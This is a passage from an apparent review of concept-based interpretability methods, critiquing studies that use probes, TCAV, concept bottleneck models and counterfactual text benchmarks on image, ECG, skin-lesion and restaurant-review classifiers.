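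Randomly flipped labels do not quite meet the second condition, although Schmalwasser and colleagues use them as the example of harmless noise. In the boat pictures, the average error is −0.25 where there is a boat, because a flip there can only turn "present" into "absent". For an activation that is 1 for boats and 0 otherwise, the average product of activation and error is 0.5 × (−0.25), or −0.125. The fitted probe outputs 0.75 for boats and 0.25 for everything else, instead of the true values of 1 and 0. Its loss is not the lowest possible, so it is unfaithful by the strict definition. It still puts every picture on the right side of 0.5, so its accuracy is unaffected. Errors that average zero for every image, such as random noise added to a continuous score, would meet the condition exactly.

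### A ranking that puts the worst labels first

Schmalwasser and colleagues turn the condition into a measure. For each concept and activation, they compute the absolute correlation between the labelling error and the activation across the images, then average these correlations. They warn that a projection is likely to be unfaithful when errors are both large and strongly correlated with the activations, and suggest using the correlation to rank imperfect labellers.

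On the Elements task images, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. By this criterion, Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend Grounding DINO, which had the lowest correlation. But this ranking is the reverse of the ranking by the oracle's accuracy, which was 0.04 with labels from Grounding DINO, 0.54 with those from CLIP and 0.78 with those from DINOv3.

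Three labellers are too few to show that the measure is generally misleading, since a random ordering would be the exact reverse of the correct one one time in six. The correlations are also very close together. The comparison also mixes two methods, because the model with Grounding DINO labels learns from yes-or-no detections, while the other two learn from similarity scores. Still, this is the only case where the ranking can be checked against a known answer, and the two do not match.

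Part of the reason may be that a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the errors. A labeller that is wrong about 1% of the images can have the same correlation as one that is wrong about 40%, although the first does far less damage. The averages in the condition above do depend on size, so they would be a more natural basis for a ranking.

Correlation also does not separate harmful errors from harmless ones well. In the boat example, suppose one activation tracks boats and another tracks water. The errors of the labeller that confuses boats with water have an absolute correlation of 0.45 with each activation. The random errors have correlations of 0.50 and 0.30, an average of 0.40. These averages are close, even though the labeller with random errors produces a perfect boat probe and the other produces a water probe. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that the correlations effectively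 vanished for randomly flipped labels on Elements. That could happen if no single activation tracks a concept closely, but one cannot count on it in other networks.

Concept accuracy would have been no better a guide, since Grounding DINO also scores highest on it, with 0.85 on the task images. This is partly because only three of the ten concepts are present in each image, so a model can miss many of them and still score well. Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but often missed the other concepts when they were present. A model that always recognises the colour but marks every shape and texture "absent" makes two errors in ten, for a concept accuracy of 80%. However, it identifies only one of the three properties that define the class, so with three shapes and three textures the oracle would be right one time in nine, or 11%.

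Rare concepts therefore inflate the 0.85, but they do not fully explain an oracle accuracy of 0.04, which is barely above guessing. Differences in scale between the concepts' scores might explain the rest. A concept that Grounding DINO seldom reports gets low scores in every image, so it may score below the other colours or shapes even where it is present. The AUC for each concept would help here too.

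Grounding DINO was trained on natural photographs, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its failures to the unfamiliar shapes on white backgrounds. It may do better on images like those in its training data. On 50 of the CUB concepts, all three labellers again made errors that correlated with the activations, though some of these may be errors in the human labels.

### Roman law and a nonlinear concept layer

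In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness using names unrelated to the images instead of random weights. They built post-hoc CBMs for 100 classes of ImageNet, using a vision-language model to score how well each image fitted each name on a list. Accuracy was still above 85% when the list consisted of random letter strings or terms from an article on Roman law.

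They trace this to the use of two linear layers in a row. If the concept layer multiplies the activations by a matrix A and the final classifier multiplies the result by a matrix B, the class scores are BA times the activations, so the two layers together act as a single linear classifier. To remedy this, they make the concept layer nonlinear. It passes the activations through one linear layer, replaces negative results with zero, and applies a second linear layer. The final classifier is still linear, so it can no longer undo the whole computation by multiplying matrices.

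With this change, accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower with random strings than with relevant concepts. The nonlinear model reached 85.5% with relevant concepts, so it still classified roughly 60% of the images correctly with random strings, compared with 1% for guessing. Accuracy now depends on the list of concepts, but a meaningless list can still produce fairly high accuracy.

The sensitivity does not extend to the names of the concepts in any architecture. Shuffling the names in a finished model, so that the score called "striped" is now called "wooden", makes the explanations wrong but leaves every prediction the same, because the final classifier receives only numbers. Task accuracy can show that a set of scores carries information about the classes, but not that each score has the right name. The oracle test would detect the shuffle.

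The nonlinear step reduces accuracy somewhat. The final classifier reached 82.3%, while a linear classifier applied directly to the same backbone reached 91.3%. To narrow the gap, Tapli and colleagues trained the final classifier to imitate the linear one as well as to predict the labels, which raised its accuracy to 85.5%. This training rewards the final classifier for recovering whatever information the linear one used, whether or not it matches a named concept. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that someone still needs to test these models for leakage.

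They also propose a way to reject a bad list of concepts before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest similarity scores, convert the scores to shares that add up to 1, and compute the entropy of the shares, −Σ p·ln p. The entropy is 4.61 if all 100 concepts fit equally well, and lower if a few stand out. On the ImageNet classes, it averaged 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. On CUB, the averages were much closer together: 4.31 for the bird attributes, 4.49 for Roman law and 4.55 for random strings.

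The small gap on CUB could come from the length of the lists, since the random list had 2,500 strings and CUB has at most 312 attributes. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the entropy is about 4.1 for a complete list of 100 concepts but about 4.5 for the top 100 of 2,500, because the highest scores on a long list are similar. Comparing the attributes with an equally long list of random strings would show how much of the gap is due to the attributes' meaning.

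## Heart-rhythm and skin-lesion classifiers tested with clinical concepts

Medical datasets rarely label both the diagnosis and the concepts that doctors use to reach it. One hospital may have thousands of skin photographs labelled "melanoma" or "harmless mole", while the photographs labelled for streaks or a bluish veil come from another clinic, with different patients and a different camera. Analysts therefore take concept data from a separate dataset, as in the previous section. This is harder in medicine because one patient can supply thousands of examples, and because clinical concepts usually occur together with the disease, which is why doctors look for them.

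### Separate patients for the classifier and for the probe

Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, tested a detector of atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm. AF can come and go, and *A Focused Survey of ECG Datasets* notes that short recordings may miss it. The team used the Long Term AF Database, which has 84 recordings of about a day each, and cut them into 10-second windows. This could produce about 726,000 windows (8,640 per day of recording), but from at most 84 people.

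Splitting these windows at random would make the test too easy, because windows from the same patient would appear in both the training and test sets. The shape of a heartbeat trace depends on the person and on electrode placement, so a network could learn to recognise patients instead of AF. If five patients were in AF all day and five never were, a network that only recognised the ten individuals would classify every test window correctly but do no better than chance on new patients. Jennah and colleagues therefore tested their network only on patients who were not in the training set, and it reached an AUC of 0.976.

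A probe can take the same shortcut. If three patients supply most of the windows with abnormal beats, a probe can learn the shape of those patients' traces, and testing it on other windows from the same three will not reveal this. Neither will refitting it on new samples of windows from the same patients. The probe therefore needs to be tested on patients it wasn't trained on. Ideally, its training patients would also be new to the classifier, since a network may represent patients from its training data differently from new ones.

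Jennah and colleagues met part of this standard. They fitted the probes on data from the patients used to train and tune the classifier, then computed the TCAV scores on test windows. They did not report the probes' accuracy, so it is unknown how well the probes recognise the concepts in new patients.

### A concept that follows the diagnosis

Separating patients does not remove the correlation between concept and disease. Suppose a concept is present in 90 of 100 diseased recordings and 10 of 100 healthy ones. A probe that detects only the disease marks the concept as present in every diseased recording and absent in every healthy one. It is correct for 90 recordings in each group, so its accuracy is 90% even though it does not detect the concept.

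The test becomes informative when each of the four combinations of disease and concept, present or absent, has the same number of recordings. The probe is then right about the diseased recordings that have the concept and the healthy ones that lack it, and wrong about the rest, so its accuracy is 50%. However, balancing the set this way discards most of the recordings. Only 10 healthy recordings have the concept and only 10 diseased ones lack it, so the largest balanced set has 40 of the original 200.

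Testing on healthy recordings alone also removes the link, but the disease probe would still reach 90% accuracy by always predicting "absent", though its AUC would be 50%.

A CAV fitted to a mixture of diseased and healthy recordings may point towards the disease. If it does, its TCAV score for the disease will be high whatever concept it is meant to represent. Jennah and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a second set of CAVs only on windows without AF.

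### Nine associations and five networks

They tested three concepts: irregular timing between heartbeats, the proportion of abnormal (ectopic) beats, and closeness in time to a change of rhythm. They derived these from the beat and rhythm annotations in the same database, so the diagnosis and concepts come from the same recordings, which avoids the shift between datasets.

For each concept, they fitted CAVs at three depths of the network. In each of 200 runs, they used up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 without it, and fitted a matching CAV to random labels as a baseline. They compared the two sets of 200 TCAV scores with a permutation test, which measures how often randomly reshuffling the scores between the sets produces as large a difference in their averages, and corrected for making nine comparisons.

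Finally, they trained four more copies of the network, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training batches, and repeated the controlled test on each. In the table, a plus means the concept's TCAV scores were significantly above the baseline, and a minus means they were significantly below it. The last column covers all five networks, including the original.

| Concept | Layer | All windows | Windows without AF | Five networks: plus / minus / not significant |
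|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | + | + | 5 / 0 / 0 |
| Irregular timing | Middle | − | − | 2 / 2 / 1 |
| Irregular timing | Final | − | + | 3 / 0 / 2 |
| Ectopic beats | Early | + | + | 5 / 0 / 0 |
| Ectopic beats | Middle | − | − | 3 / 2 / 0 |
| Ectopic beats | Final | not significant | + | 4 / 0 / 1 |
| Rhythm change | Early | + | + | 2 / 3 / 0 |
| Rhythm change | Middle | + | not significant | 0 / 4 / 1 |
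| Rhythm change | Final | − | − | 2 / 2 / 1 |

Controlling for the diagnosis changed three of the nine results. At the final layer, irregular timing switched from counting against AF to counting for it. The other six results kept their sign and stayed significant. An analyst with only one network would probably have taken that as confirmation.

Retraining contradicted four of the six associations. For example, the association between rhythm changes and atrial fibrillation at the final layer was highly significant before and after the control, but it was positive in two of the five networks and negative in two others. Only irregular timing and ectopic beats passed both the control and the retraining check, and only at the early layer.

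Jennah and colleagues count a third success, for rhythm changes at the middle layer. But their rule requires a significant result in both the original network and the four copies, and the original network's result was not significant, so this case should count as inconclusive. They also call the concept "proximity" in some places and "distance" in others, so it is unclear whether a plus refers to windows near a rhythm change or far from one.

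The two remaining results may be a single finding. Outside AF, ectopic beats are a common cause of irregular timing, so removing the AF windows makes the two CAVs more likely to pick up the same thing. Their signs agree in 14 of the 15 combinations of network and layer, counting non-significant results. The cosine between the two CAVs would show how much they overlap. If each sign were random, with positive and negative equally likely, all five networks would agree one time in 16, so one such agreement among several concepts and layers is moderate evidence at best.

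A network may still use a concept when the sign is reversed, as Jennah and colleagues point out. In the earlier sofa example, two accurate probes gave opposite TCAV scores for the same network. All five networks might respond to irregular timing in the same way and differ only in their CAVs. A more direct test would be to edit AF recordings so that the beats are evenly spaced and measure whether each network's AF score falls.

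### What 84 recordings can support

The 200 runs per test make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they measure only how much the result depends on the choice of windows within one network and one group of patients.

The number of windows is misleading too, because windows from the same person resemble each other. A standard approximation for the effective number of independent examples is

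n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of windows, m the number per patient and ρ the correlation between windows from the same patient. Jennah and colleagues do not give the number of test patients. If they held out 17, or a fifth, and used every window, n would be 146,880. With a correlation of only 0.1, those windows would be worth about 170 independent ones.

Controlling for diagnosis does not control for other differences between patients, such as age, medication and recording equipment. Patients who often switch rhythm supply most of the windows near a rhythm change, so the CAV for those windows might reflect traits of these patients more than how close a window is to a rhythm change. Retraining does not test this either, because all five networks used the same split of patients. Repeating the analysis with other splits would be useful.

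The study also covers one network design and one database. The five networks show that a significant, controlled result can reverse, but not how often this happens elsewhere, and Jennah and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

### Skin-lesion concepts that match the textbook

*On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Lucieri, Malik and colleagues, 2020) uses diagnosis labels and concept labels from different collections. The classifier distinguishes melanoma from naevi (moles) and from seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. It was trained on 9,640 images and is one of seven networks that another team had combined for a 2017 competition. The seven networks together reached an AUC of 87.4% for melanoma, but that figure does not apply to the single network explained in the paper.

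The concepts came from two smaller collections of magnified skin photographs, PH² with 200 images and derm7pt with 823. The concepts include a pigment network (a grid of brown lines), streaks at the edge of the lesion, and a blue-whitish veil. Several can be regular, which suggests a naevus, or irregular, which suggests melanoma. The researchers fitted 20 CAVs per concept and evaluated them on images from the competition. Teams often pool the few public collections of skin images, so an analyst should check that the classifier was not trained on the concept images. Lucieri and colleagues do not report such a check.

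On derm7pt, every probe was significantly more accurate than probes fitted to random labels. On PH², many were close to that baseline in accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the small number of positive examples (only 25 images show regression structures, for instance). They left out concepts whose probes were less than 55% accurate.

The TCAV scores agreed closely with dermatological knowledge. Typical pigment networks, regular streaks and regular dots counted towards naevi, while the irregular versions of these features and the blue-whitish veil counted towards melanoma. Lucieri and colleagues conclude that the network uses disease-related concepts much as dermatologists do.

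But CAVs that captured only the diagnosis would give the same pattern. Irregular streaks are more common in melanomas, so a probe for them can succeed partly by detecting melanoma. Its CAV then raises the melanoma score and lowers the naevus score. Regular streaks are more common in naevi, so their CAV does the opposite. The study doesn't control for the diagnosis, so the agreement with textbooks doesn't show whether the network uses streaks or recognises melanomas in some other way.

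The scores for seborrheic keratosis illustrate this concern. The concept data contained only melanomas and naevi, because Lucieri and colleagues had dropped the 45 keratosis images from derm7pt. Even so, the concepts affected the keratosis score much as they affected the melanoma score. A CAV that encoded "not a naevus" would raise both scores. Pigment networks were an exception. They lowered the keratosis score but not the melanoma score, so at least that CAV seems to encode something besides the diagnosis.

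Fitting each CAV on melanomas alone, then again on naevi alone, would test this without new labels. Some concepts would have few examples, but derm7pt has 237 images with irregular streaks and 182 with a blue-whitish veil.

### Plausible scores from poor probes

The peer-reviewed *Explaining Explainability* ran a similar test with more attention to the probes. It used a ResNet50 trained to detect melanoma on a 2019 collection, with an AUC of 0.91. The paper took 12 clinical concepts from derm7pt and added its own labels for three possible spurious cues: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. These cues resemble the planted hospital tags described earlier, but they occur naturally.

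Each CAV used 70 images with the concept. The comparison images were random or, for the clinical concepts, images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept.

| Probes | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clinical concepts, random comparison images | 50–65% |
| Clinical concepts, comparison images labelled "absent" | 60–75% |
| Rulers, dark corners, dark borders | 80–90% |

The probes were much better at detecting rulers and dark edges than at detecting what a dermatologist looks for. Yet the TCAV scores for the clinical concepts would have given an analyst who saw only them no reason to doubt the probes. Irregular features scored high for melanoma, many scores were consistent from layer to layer, and the better and worse sets of probes gave similar results.

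One possible explanation is that the network represents the diagnosis strongly and the concept weakly. A poor probe for an irregular feature may then still point slightly towards melanoma. That is enough for a high score, because TCAV counts how often the directional derivative is positive and ignores its size. Repeating the test at another layer would often give the same result, because that layer also represents the diagnosis.

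Another reason the researchers rejected the scores was that, with "absent" comparison images, CAVs for opposite features were often more similar to each other than to CAVs for unrelated features. For example, the CAV for regular blood vessels had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular vessels and zero or less with all the others. The researchers suspect that the shared comparison images caused this, which could also have happened with the false-positive probes for horses.

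This similarity may be less damaging than the researchers suggest. The comparison images contain neither regular nor irregular vessels, so both CAVs should partly represent the presence of vessels. Comparing regular vessels directly with irregular ones would isolate regularity. The low accuracies are a stronger reason for caution, and they support the researchers' conclusion that neither set of clinical CAVs gives meaningful scores.

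The results for the spurious cues were inconclusive despite the better probes. Rulers counted towards melanoma at one layer and against it at a later one, although the two probes' accuracies differed by less than a percentage point. The evidence that the classifier responds to dark corners was weak. The spurious score described earlier would test the classifier's reliance on rulers more directly.

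### Changing the hospital or the camera

A classifier may also be used at a hospital whose images look different. *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, by Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues, tests how this affects the explanations. The researchers trained 16 network designs on each of three skin-image collections (BCN20000, HAM10000 and MSK), which gave 48 classifiers of melanomas and naevi. The collections were made with different equipment, so their images differ in brightness and contrast, for example. For every classifier, the researchers fitted CAVs for eight concepts on derm7pt and computed TCAV scores on each of the three collections.

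The combined score was the average of the individual scores, after each score that should be low according to dermatology was subtracted from 1. For example, if regular streaks score 0.9 for naevi and 0.2 for melanoma, they contribute 0.9 and 0.8. A combined score of 1 means complete agreement with dermatology.

These combined scores differed little between collections. The largest difference for each classifier averaged between 0.019 and 0.056, depending on the training collection and the type of concept, and the largest single difference was 0.238. The researchers conclude that shifts between collections leave concept knowledge largely unaffected and that one can use TCAV "without effort to manage generalizability".

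That conclusion is too broad, because only the images used for counting changed. The CAVs stayed the same, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues had changed the images used for fitting. The three collections have no concept labels, so nobody knows whether a probe fitted on derm7pt detects a blue-whitish veil in a BCN20000 image. The domain discriminator from the previous section could at least estimate how much the network's activations differ between the collections.

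The choice of layer may also have made stable scores almost inevitable. The researchers placed the CAVs just after the last convolutional layer, where little computation remains. If the rest of the network were linear, as in the toy classifier at the start, the TCAV score would be exactly 0 or 1 for any collection, even one of unrelated images. Some scores did change, because real classifiers can have nonlinear steps after that layer. A test at earlier layers would be more demanding.

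Averaging also hides changes in individual concepts that offset each other. If one concept's score falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and another's rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the combined score stays at 0.7. A CAV that represents only the diagnosis would also get a perfect combined score, as explained above.

Schwinghammer and colleagues note that a classifier's accuracy, unlike their scores, often drops when it moves to a new hospital. An explanation that stays the same while accuracy falls gives a doctor no warning. A stronger study would label concepts in some images from each hospital and assess accuracy and explanations together, on patients whose images were not used to develop the classifier or the probe.

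### Retinal concepts that vary with the dataset

Averages over concepts can also hide large differences in how well a system detects each one. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) examined this in *ConceptSMILE*, using retinal photographs from four datasets. They used two existing systems, the segmentation model MedSAM and a vision-language model, to detect lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They did not test a diagnostic classifier.

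The researchers blacked out parts of each image and measured the correlation between how strongly this affected the concept's region and how much the system's response changed. For vessels, the vision-language model's correlation was between 0.58 and 0.71 in all four datasets, but for lesions it ranged from 0.18 to 0.45. MedSAM's correlation for vessels was 0.50 in one dataset and 0.13 in another. They also added a hospital logo and measured how much of the explanation stayed the same, with 1 meaning no change. MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc scored at least 0.91 in three datasets and 0.45 in the fourth.

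These figures are rough because there are only 10 images per dataset. Some other figures in the paper are unreliable because the same six values appear in two tables, once as the vision-language model's attribution accuracy on one dataset and once as a different measure on another dataset. The correlations still support reporting results separately for each concept and each hospital, since a system that finds vessels reliably may respond to lesions much less predictably.

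## Restaurant reviews rewritten to change one concept

A person can rewrite a restaurant review so that the waiter is friendly instead of rude and leave the rest alone. This makes text easier to edit than a heart recording, which is hard to alter so that only the spacing of the beats changes. The two versions of the review form a counterfactual pair. Running a classifier on both shows how much its output depends on the waiter's behavior, without a probe. The analyst can then check an explanation against that result.

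*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) compares explanation methods using pairs of restaurant reviews, each made up of a review and a version rewritten to change one concept. The classifiers predict a review's star rating. The concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each can be positive, negative or unknown (not expressed in the review).

### Fifteen thousand texts from 2,299 reviews

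Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to change one aspect, for example by making the food bad or removing any opinion of it, and leave everything else alone. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers labelled each aspect of every text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. A label counted if at least three of the five agreed. By this standard, 99% of the edits achieved their goal.

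An original and its edits always stay in the same part of the data, so no classifier is tested on a review after training on another version of it. The larger of the two training sets has 11,728 texts, and the smaller has 1,755, with only one version of each review. Abraham and colleagues used the smaller set because a classifier trained on several versions of a review could learn the effect of an edit directly from the differences between them.

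The same worker could contribute edits to both the training and test data, so a classifier might learn workers' habits. This seems a minor problem, because a language model trained to tell ten of the workers apart by their texts was right 14% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The classifiers were three pretrained language networks (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) and an LSTM, which is an older design. Abraham and colleagues trained each five times from different random starts to predict two, three or five rating classes.

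### The effect of one edit on one prediction

The individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) is the change in a classifier's output when one concept changes and the situation behind the text stays the same. With one original *x* and one edit *x′*, the estimate is

ICaCE = N(x′) − N(x),

where N gives a probability for each star rating.

One diner wrote, "The food was average, but the service was terrible." Three of five workers read this as negative about the food, and the majority rating was two stars. After an edit from "average" to "above average", the majority rating was three stars. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities:

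| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Edited | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Effect | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.10 | 0 |

An explanation method has to estimate the last row without access to the edited review. Abraham and colleagues measure the error between the estimated and actual rows in three ways. The cosine distance (one minus the cosine) compares only their directions, and the norm difference compares only their lengths. The L2 distance is the length of the difference between the rows, so it depends on both direction and length.

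The effect here has a length of 0.42. If a method estimates half of each number, its cosine distance is 0, and its norm difference and L2 distance are both 0.21. If it also gets every sign wrong, the cosine distance is 2 and the L2 distance is 0.64, but the norm difference is still 0.21. A method's overall error is the average over all pairs.

The average effect of changing a concept shows how strongly a classifier responds to it. When the food went from negative to positive, BERT's predicted rating rose by an average of 1.90 stars and the human rating by 1.84. When the service did, they rose by 1.42 and 0.98. Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT captured the real effects, but its response to service was about 45% stronger than the raters'. An explanation that matched the raters' response to service would therefore understate BERT's.

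### A baseline that most methods fail to beat

The simple baseline, Approx, searches for another diner's review with the labels that the edited review should have, such as good food and bad service. It then subtracts the classifier's output for the original review from its output for the other diner's review. Another network predicts the labels, so Approx needs no human labels at test time.

These are the errors for BERT with five rating classes. Lower is better.

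| Method | How it estimates the effect | Cosine | Norm difference | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | Compares the review with another that has the target labels | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | Predicts the classifier's output from the aspect labels | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for reviews with the new and old value | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| INLP | Removes the concept from the activations | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
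| CausaLM | Trains a second network not to encode the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | Takes derivatives along the CAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit for the prediction among the concepts | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random | Subtracts two random probability vectors | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Only INLP had a lower cosine distance than the baseline, and the difference was within the variation between random starts. No method had a lower norm difference than the baseline. S-Learner had the lowest L2 distance. Abraham and colleagues see the baseline's strong results as evidence that the field needs better methods.

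The baseline is not very good either. TCAV's L2 distance and norm difference are nearly equal, which would happen if its estimates were close to zero, since both measures would then be about the length of the true effect. If so, the true effects have an average length of about 0.8, and a method that always estimated zero effect would do about as well as the baseline, whose L2 distance is 0.81. The baseline often gets the direction roughly right, but the other diner's review differs from the original in many more ways than its labels.

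TCAV's cosine distance is no better than random, but the test put it at a disadvantage. Abraham and colleagues used the derivatives themselves instead of counting positive ones, and the method's input did not include whether the food was getting better or worse. Suppose that TCAV's output for a review has a cosine of 0.8 with the effect of better food. The effect of worse food points the opposite way, so the same output has a cosine of −0.8 with it. The two distances, 0.2 and 1.8, average 1. If the test pairs cover both directions about equally, even a well-aligned CAV could score near 1.00. The result is a good reason not to use TCAV to predict the effect of a particular edit, but weak evidence that the CAVs were wrong.

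INLP had no such information either, but the text can indicate the direction, because removing praise lowers a rating and removing a complaint raises it.

### What else an edit changes

CEBaB also pairs two edits of the same review. In one pair, the first edit was meant to make the ambiance bad and produced "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The second was meant to hide the diner's opinion of the ambiance and produced "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The first got one star and the second five. Three of five workers read the first as negative about the ambiance, and three of five could not tell the diner's opinion of it from the second, so both edits met their goals. The difference in a classifier's output between the two counts as the effect of no longer mentioning bad ambiance, even though one review is negative about the whole visit and the other is positive. The labels cover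 only four aspects, so they cannot show changes to anything else, such as price or general enthusiasm.

Different workers also make different edits. In 176 cases, two workers edited the same review with the same goal, and most of these pairs of edits differed by at most one star in their majority rating. Abraham and colleagues consider this a minor problem. It probably is for food, but making a noisy restaurant quiet raises the rating by only 0.72 stars on average, so for noise the choice of editor can matter as much as the concept. Averaging over many edits would reduce this randomness, but the error measure compares estimates with single edits, so even a perfect method would not have zero error.

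A fluent edit may also be unlike anything a diner would write. Many workers replaced most of the characters in a review, and some of the results combine disgusting food with very friendly staff who honoured every request. The classifier's response to such a text may be a poor guide to how it handles the reviews it usually receives. Pasting horses into kitchens raised the same problem. A useful control would be to have workers rewrite reviews without changing any aspect and measure how much the classifier's output changes.

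### Counterfactuals written by a language model

The baseline did not keep its lead on CEBaB. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gat and colleagues found in 2023 that asking a large language model to edit the review gave better estimates than finding a similar one. On the benchmark that *LIBERTy* introduces, finding a similar text gives better estimates than asking a model to edit it.

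Toker and colleagues used equations instead of having people edit texts. Each equation determines one concept from other concepts and a random number. GPT-4o turns the values into a text, using a fixed persona and template. To make a counterfactual, they keep the random numbers, persona and template, change one concept, and recompute every concept that depends on it. GPT-4o then writes the new text.

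One of the three datasets consists of simulated interviews with nurses. Its equation for the department rounds

0.5·G + 0.4·R + 0.4 + noise

to a whole number from 0 to 3. G is 1 for men and 0 for women, and R is a code for race. Take a man with R = 0 and noise of 0.8. The sum is 1.7, which rounds to 2, the code for psychiatry. If he were a woman, the sum would be 1.2, which rounds to 1, the code for intensive care. One of the published pairs makes exactly this change, from a male psychiatric nurse to a female nurse in intensive care.

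The effect of gender in this benchmark therefore includes the effect of moving to another department, while CEBaB's workers were told to hold everything else constant. Both effects are legitimate, but a method can estimate one well and the other badly.

The other datasets contain forum posts about symptoms and personal statements from job applicants. The three datasets have about 3,200 pairs in total. Toker and colleagues tested explanations of three fine-tuned networks and two larger language models, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o. The error in the table is the mean of the three CEBaB distances. The order score measures how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on a class, so guessing would give about 0.5.

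| Method | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by similarity in a fine-tuned network | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concepts, as in the CEBaB baseline | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Edits by a language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that language models score well on CEBaB for imitating human editors, not for finding causal effects. That is plausible, but their own benchmark is biased against language models. Gemini did not have the benchmark's equations, so it had no basis for moving a female nurse to intensive care, as the equations require. The matching methods also chose from texts that GPT-4o had written by the same process as the test texts, while Gemini's edits introduced a different style.

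Toker and colleagues say they used the best of four prompts, but their table gives that prompt an error of 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the prompt to hold all other concepts fixed. Using that second prompt would have reduced the error slightly but would not have closed the gap.

The winning method also has an advantage that may not carry over to other classifiers. It measures similarity with a DeBERTa network trained to predict the label, and one of the classifiers is the same kind of network, trained for the same task. The method's error was 0.16 for that classifier but 0.48 for GPT-4o, where matching by concepts did almost as well (0.52 to 0.53).

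CAVs did not do well here either. Toker and colleagues combined them with ConceptSHAP to rank concepts by overall importance. For one classifier of the nurse interviews, the method's top three included only one of the three concepts with the largest effects. Picking three of the seven concepts at random would get 1.3 right on average.

In some generated pairs, a concept may also change in the equations without changing in the text. Human readers could find or infer 94% of the concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the personal statements.

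Counterfactual pairs can also measure a classifier's sensitivity directly, without any explanation method. Changing a nurse's gender moved GPT-4o's output by 0.59, summed over the classes, compared with 1.19 for the fine-tuned DeBERTa. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's later training discouraged it from using demographic traits. However, GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race in the same dataset than any other model. It also had not learned the planted effects from training examples, as the fine-tuned networks had, and this difference is enough to explain its weaker reaction to gender.

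### Removing a concept from the activations

Removing the concept inside the network avoids the need to write a new text. *Amnesic Probing* does this with INLP, the removal method in the CEBaB comparison:

1. Fit a linear probe for the property, with direction *v* of length 1.
2. Replace each activation vector *h* with h − (h·v)v, which has nothing left along *v*.
3. Fit a new probe to the result and repeat, until no probe does more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common value.
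4. Pass the result to the rest of the network and measure how much worse it does its task.

For properties with several values, each round removes one direction per value. The researchers tested how well BERT predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, because any large removal does some damage. The table gives word accuracy in percent, which was 94 before any removal.

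| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
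| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The evidence is strongest for the 12 parts of speech, where removing the property lowered accuracy by 32 points and random removal lowered it by about 4. For grammatical relations, random removal also caused most of the drop, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves only 30. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, accuracy was 4.7% after both kinds of removal.

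Phrase boundaries show the opposite pattern. A probe can find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, but removing that information did no harm. The researchers suggest that it may matter only in earlier layers. They also found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removing a property. With six properties, though, a rank correlation would have to reach nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant, so the individual cases are more convincing than the correlation.

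The main criticism is that a probe's direction can include information that only co-occurs with the concept. In the toy classifier from the first section, the class score is 2·z1, the concept raises only z2, and the probe data give the CAV (0.6, 0.8). An input with both the concept and the co-occurring feature has activations (3, 4) and a score of 6. Its component along the CAV is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0). The score falls to 0, although the classifier never used the concept.

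The random control does not detect this, because removing a random direction would leave an average score of 3. *Amnesic Probing* has a second control, which gives the network the correct value of the property as an extra input and retrains the later layers. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop. In the toy case it would recover, because the concept and its companion always occur together, so the network can infer z1 from the label. The paper acknowledges that the procedure may also remove unrelated properties even if accuracy recovers. A better safeguard is to fit the probe on data in which the concept and its companion vary independently. The CAV would then be (0, 1), and removing it would leave the score at 6.

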